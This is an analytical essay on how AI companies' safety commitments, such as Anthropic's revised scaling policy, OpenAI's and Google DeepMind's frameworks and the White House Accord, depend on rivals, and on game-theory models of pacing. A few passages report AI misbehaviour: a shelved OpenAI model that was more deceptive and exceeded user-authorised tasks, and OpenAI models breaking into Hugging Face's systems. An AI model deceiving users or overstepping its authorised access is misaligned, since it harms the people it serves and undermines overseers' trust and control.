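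Keeping the promise had been manageable so far, but the next levels would have been much harder to meet. They implied a need to protect models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

### Why did Anthropic drop it?

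On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause whenever it could not meet the next level. Many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would follow only under certain conditions. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

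Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) describes a collective action problem, in which each developer's choices affect a risk that everyone shares. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

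How much one company's pause would reduce the danger depends on the type of risk. Suppose that four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one loss of control is 18.5 per cent, and it falls to 14.3 per cent if one developer stops. But if the danger is a terrorist who needs only one unprotected model and can use any of the four, the risk stays the same when one developer stops, because the terrorist can use another model. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for accidents.

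By its own account, Anthropic changed its promise before a careless rival had put it in this position. Version 3.0 states that the situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and version 3.4 repeats this. The United States had similarly reacted in advance to Soviet missile defences. Anthropic's change also went further than its earlier exception allowed. The 2024 clause required that a specific rival had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold, and that Anthropic publicly admit the overall risk was serious. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic avoided both requirements.

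Karnofsky gives competition a smaller role. He says the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws in the policy, and that he had wanted it for about a year. Under the old policy, he argues, staff knew that declaring a model dangerous could have severe consequences, which distorted their judgement of the risk. Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. A model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge without showing that it would help anyone build a weapon. Nine months after Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high.

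These explanations are compatible. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled staff discussing a policy of this kind as early as January 2025, so it is unlikely that any one competitor's release prompted the change. Still, an unclear test is a reason to improve the test, and Anthropic needed the argument about rivals to explain why it would proceed if the test clearly showed danger.

| Version | If a rival builds a dangerous model without good safeguards |
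|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic keeps its own safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation |
| 2026 | Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards but has not promised to pause until it has stronger ones |

### When would Anthropic still wait?

The new policy includes conditional thresholds. Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would affect what Anthropic does.

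| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Safeguards at least as good overall as those competitors' | Yes |
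| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A rival's gain can now release Anthropic from its promise to delay. If it is delaying because it has a large lead, it may stop delaying once a competitor catches up. In a close race, it must delay only if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so one competitor without them removes the obligation. None of the three situations in Anthropic's table covers the case its argument describes, where two companies have equally advanced models but one has weak safeguards. For cases outside the table, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

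The first two promises also take effect late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count a model that only kept progress from slowing down. For example, if the rate of progress would have fallen by half without AI researchers but stayed constant with them, AI would account for half of all progress, but the model would still not meet the threshold.

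Some rules apply earlier, including a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also has public goals that it describes as non-binding. It met one of them, a better automated method for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). This shows that non-binding goals can produce results, at least when they do not require the company to hold back a model.

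### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not follow, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regret losing the signal of a pause, because they think a company that gave up revenue would have convinced governments of the danger more effectively than a published report could.

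Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it would not keep. If the company had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They worry more that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reporting. Eleven companies had published similar frameworks after Anthropic did.

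Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before a release made it necessary. He objects that people relied on the promise, and says a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. He now treats Anthropic's policies as statements of intent. He also expects the argument about competitors to become a universal excuse and to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices.

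The record supports the complaint that people relied on the scaling policy as a firm commitment. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the talk about not pushing the frontier was vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Thomas conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the promise sound firmer than it was. Karnofsky correctly replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but the 2023 text described future updates as mostly incremental, which gave readers little reason to expect a change of this size.

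A promise constrains a company only if breaking it harms the company. Anthropic's change drew critical headlines and lost it the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely, but the company listed its shares on the stock market before the end of the year. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone. Customers who disliked the change therefore had few stricter developers to switch to.

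### What do OpenAI and Google promise?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI appears never to have applied this clause, which would be easy to avoid because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and ahead. It could estimate that Anthropic had a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and still continue, if it put its own chance at 60 per cent. Every developer has reasons to be optimistic about its own progress, so one that was behind might realise it later than others.

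OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though that condition alone would let them fall close to the rival's level.

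In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommends safeguards for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The company does not specify how lax a rival would have to be to affect that decision, or promise to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

| Document | What a rival does | How the developer may respond |
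|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Comes close to building general AI first, and is safety-conscious | Stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relaxes its requirements, publicly and within limits |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Does not adopt similar safeguards | May not adopt its own |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Catches up with Anthropic's lead | May stop delaying |

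Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced that it was lowering a safeguard under these clauses. OpenAI's silence is fairly informative, because it promised to acknowledge any such change. Google made no equivalent promise, so outsiders might not find out if it lowered a safeguard.

### Why have companies held models back?

Companies have delayed or restricted several models, but few of these decisions can be traced to a published limit. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. That August, two recent computer science graduates published a copy of about the same size, and OpenAI released its own in November. OpenAI had set no threshold for withholding or releasing the model. The copy made further delay less useful, though it did not force the release.

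In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations. Amodei later listed the delay to Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions in his reply to Calvin. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Anthropic's scaling policy probably did not require the Mythos delay, because the company had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months before the restriction.

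OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will hold a model to a standard. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, whose release it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

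It is harder to say whether a declared threshold caused the delay. The formal capability thresholds in the 2025 framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, not deception. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned models once they reach a high level of capability, so the framework may have contributed. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and a company with no safety policy might also have held it back. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

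Anthropic's position also shifted in the autumn. In September, Amodei called for slower capability gains across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The trigger was apparently progress in its own models, not a rival's actions.

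Soon after the listing, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to improve its protection against theft and its alignment standards, and moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. Amodei called the delay precautionary, said no incident or specific concern had caused it, and did not attribute it to a threshold.

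This is the kind of unilateral step that Kaplan said in February would not help anyone, although a six-week wait is far shorter than the years the old policy might have required. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent on the day of the announcement. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to judge that progress sufficient if a competitor releases a much better model before then.

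## Can AI rivals make a shared limit hold?

Anthropic will find its delay hardest to extend if a competitor pulls ahead before January. A limit shared by all the leading developers would ease that pressure, but each would have to expect the others to keep to it. Two papers from 2026 use game theory to work out when self-interested companies or states would hold back together.

### Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model

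In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm moves further above the threshold.

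A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and never face any risk. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If they discount future profits at rate r, each unit of current profit makes this path worth

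1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant risk λ above the threshold, racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh also allow the risk to rise with distance. λ is then the "effective hazard", the constant risk under which racing would be worth the same as under the rising risk.

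If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the effective hazard has to be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per year, or about a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. The next table uses g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, and shows the value of each path as a multiple of current annual profit.

| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster per year | Joint pacing | Joint racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
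| 0.05 | 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | Either |
| 0.15 | 14% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 0.30 | 26% | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing |

### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.15, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the danger stays the same and the cautious firm falls behind. A firm with a lead can remove the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival passes it.

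A firm therefore gains from slowing alone only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. When both firms slow, each gives up only 0.1 in profit growth, because it also benefits from its rival's slower progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then races earns about 1.5 per cent less than by racing from the start.

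In this middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Public statements can help by changing those expectations, but a firm may lose nothing by breaking its word. Each firm can also help sustain the limit by pacing as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if the other ever races, a threat that is credible here.

Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by holding back. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.125. But both firms could still end up racing at any hazard up to 0.125.

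### What happens when a follower catches up

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to let it catch up. A leader that is letting its rival catch up advances at speed g if it is at the threshold. If it is above the threshold, it stops until either its rival or the threshold reaches it. Because a lead is profitable, the leader sometimes does better to race a little further before pausing. Once the firms are level, both wait for the threshold if it is still behind them, and then advance with it.

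In this equilibrium, the restraint continues after the follower's gain. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, the company may stop delaying once a competitor catches up.

The firms won't wait indefinitely, because during a pause they give up growth while their existing models remain dangerous until safety reaches the threshold. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. No constant level of risk would make them wait as long as three years. If Lifland (2026) is right in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, firms with these payoffs would race instead of pausing.

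### Hidden models

Developers usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of L years before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag is L(1 − g) ahead when its rival finds out, and it can keep that lead even if the rival starts racing.

Whether this temptation ruins an agreement depends on how dangerous racing is. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, pacing can last if the lag is at most about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, the lag can be at most four months.

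Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in each company could shorten the lag. That would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, or at least when a company had stopped pacing.

The same reasoning counts against the popular idea of withholding new capabilities from the public. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could do this, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding may prevent misuse, but it also makes it harder for each company to see what the others have. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead wants companies to release a model publicly before a waiting period begins, and to use it to build its successor only after that period ends, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026).

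The model has only two firms, and each knows the risk and the safety threshold, whereas real developers disagree about both. With more firms, any one that could reach the frontier and chose to race would expose the rest to the same danger.

### When would a state prefer a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states deciding whether to develop superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

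Each state either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The result also depends on how far apart the two states are, how uncertain they are about what building superintelligence would take, the winner's advantage (W), and the harm from losing control (C). W runs from 0 to 1, so a state that loses safely receives 1 − W. C is measured relative to a safe win, which counts as 1.

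As a simplified example, suppose that the states are evenly matched, W is 1, and a state that races against a paused rival is certain to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better if C is more than about 2.3.

That requirement is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W is 0.7, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and C only has to exceed about 1.3.

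Uncertainty about winning also favours a pause. Suppose W is 1 again, but a racing state has only an 80 per cent chance of beating a paused one, and catastrophe follows only if the racing state wins. Pausing is then better when C is above 1.5 if the rival also pauses, and when C is above 7.5 if the rival races. Between those values, both states may pause or both may race, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

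Roussel and colleagues name four situations, or "worlds".

| World | Typical condition | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | States are nearly level and fear losing the race more than losing control | Both race |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but not alone | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader fears catastrophe and the follower sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the follower races |
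| Safe harmony | Both consider loss of control extremely costly | Both pause |

The cost that matters is the one governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, but they cite open letters and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence about governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". That answer implies that the winner gains a very large advantage, and it leaves out the cost of losing control.

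### From the July statement to the White House Accord

In June, Anthropic had already offered to support a pause, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. As in February, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would mostly give others the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI also rejected decisions by a single company and said democratic governments should ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

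On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

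Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its own successors and about an incident in which OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators.

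Sam Altman agreed that the industry had to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of the three promised to slow model development.

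On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, appoint an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an independent auditor, and give a board committee responsibility for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

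The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a signatory could double its rate of progress and still comply. The Washington treaty of 1922, by contrast, capped battleship tonnage. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

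### Amodei's speed limit and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a law. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for those thresholds.

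Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait for every new model that "advances the frontier", and it decides for itself which models do. It may still use a model for safety research during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing the wait as an experiment, and considers it hopelessly inadequate.

The company also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that more than 100 further employees will move to safety and security work, and that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not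 permanent commitments.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says those limits should change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

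OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A common measure would help rivals tell whether they were observing the same limit. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The article also notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

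### Which promises are unconditional?

AI companies' firmest promises barely limit how fast they develop AI, and most of the promises that would limit it depend on other companies or on legislation.

| Promise | Does it depend on rivals or a law? | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) | No | Not directly |
| Controls and audits (the six signatories of the accord) | No | No |
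| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks (Anthropic) | No | Slightly, and for one model |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | No, but it is an experiment | Slightly |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Amodei's proposal) | Needs a law | Yes |
| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI's proposal) | Needs shared standards | Unknown, since it has no number |
| Full pause (Anthropic's June offer) | Needs several developers in several countries | Yes |

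The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's signatories as saying they would carry out its controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", which is an unconditional commitment to inspection. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI attached no condition about rivals to that statement, but it does not say what would count as surrendering control.

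*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The delay slows overall progress much less, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly low.

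Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies apply them to every new model. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and Lifland's analysis both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their estimates are not independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
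|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 5 months | Not given |

The waits add up over successive models, so the total delay exceeds one waiting period. It stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, even the legal version of his speed limit would add less than half a year.

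### Has the frontier slowed since September?

Release dates show no slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was new in July, and the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a few months after restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

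The newest models also seem more capable. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a ranking does not show how fast capability is rising.

This evidence counts against the idea that the September statements quickly slowed public releases, but it doesn't rule out that developers would have moved even faster without them. Companies had probably begun training some of the autumn's models before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic's pretraining delay can affect releases only in 2027. Release dates are also weak evidence about internal models.

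The underlying rate of progress seems to have increased. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that METR, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, had found the company's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons. A company could therefore advance more slowly than it otherwise would and still advance faster than it did a year earlier.

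The best evidence of restraint is OpenAI's statement that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It did not say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI added that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could reduce that uncertainty.

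### Would limits protect the incumbents?

Some critics think the large developers want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out of the market. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut an AI system down.

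Amodei proposes to apply the law only to frontier companies, leave them liable for harm they cause carelessly, and let states pass stricter laws. These provisions address much of the complaint about small competitors. But they don't help a company trying to become a frontier developer, which would face the new requirements just as it began to compete.

Anthropic's lobbying also weakens the reply. According to Diario TI's account of the TechCrunch report, a draft law from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said the company was lobbying for minimal oversight. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's position on state laws and liability, but Anthropic's drafts will be better evidence of what the company wants than Amodei's essay.

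Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports the critics, since joint pacing can make both firms better off. But the firms benefit by avoiding a disaster, and because the model has no customers or new entrants, it cannot show whether a real agreement would also raise prices. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

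### Would a slower America lose to China?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by 126 days and China did not slow, the delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up 10 to 20 per cent.

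Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's reply that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, including chip controls. That reply works for a delay of a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing.

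Others doubt that the companies mean to slow down at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing stronger models after September. The pretraining delay and OpenAI's pause are some evidence against this view, because each meant losing time in a close race. But a company that intended to keep racing might also accept a six-week delay to improve its security and reputation.

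Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants legislation whether or not companies' promises are sincere. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his call to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, under a bill he has introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would remove a company's freedom to abandon its own limit, but it would not bind developers in China.

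### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have made only a small start. In September, while hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents sooner, but it would not limit what either country builds.

Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei combined international coordination with continued export controls. From Beijing's position, an agreement that slowed both countries while the United States kept its advantage in chips could make the American lead permanent.

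Verification would also be difficult. Anthropic has pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an AI agreement. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. They could also find a large data centre, but would need much closer access to learn which model it was training and how capable that model was. By early December neither government appeared to have proposed a limit on the pace of frontier development.
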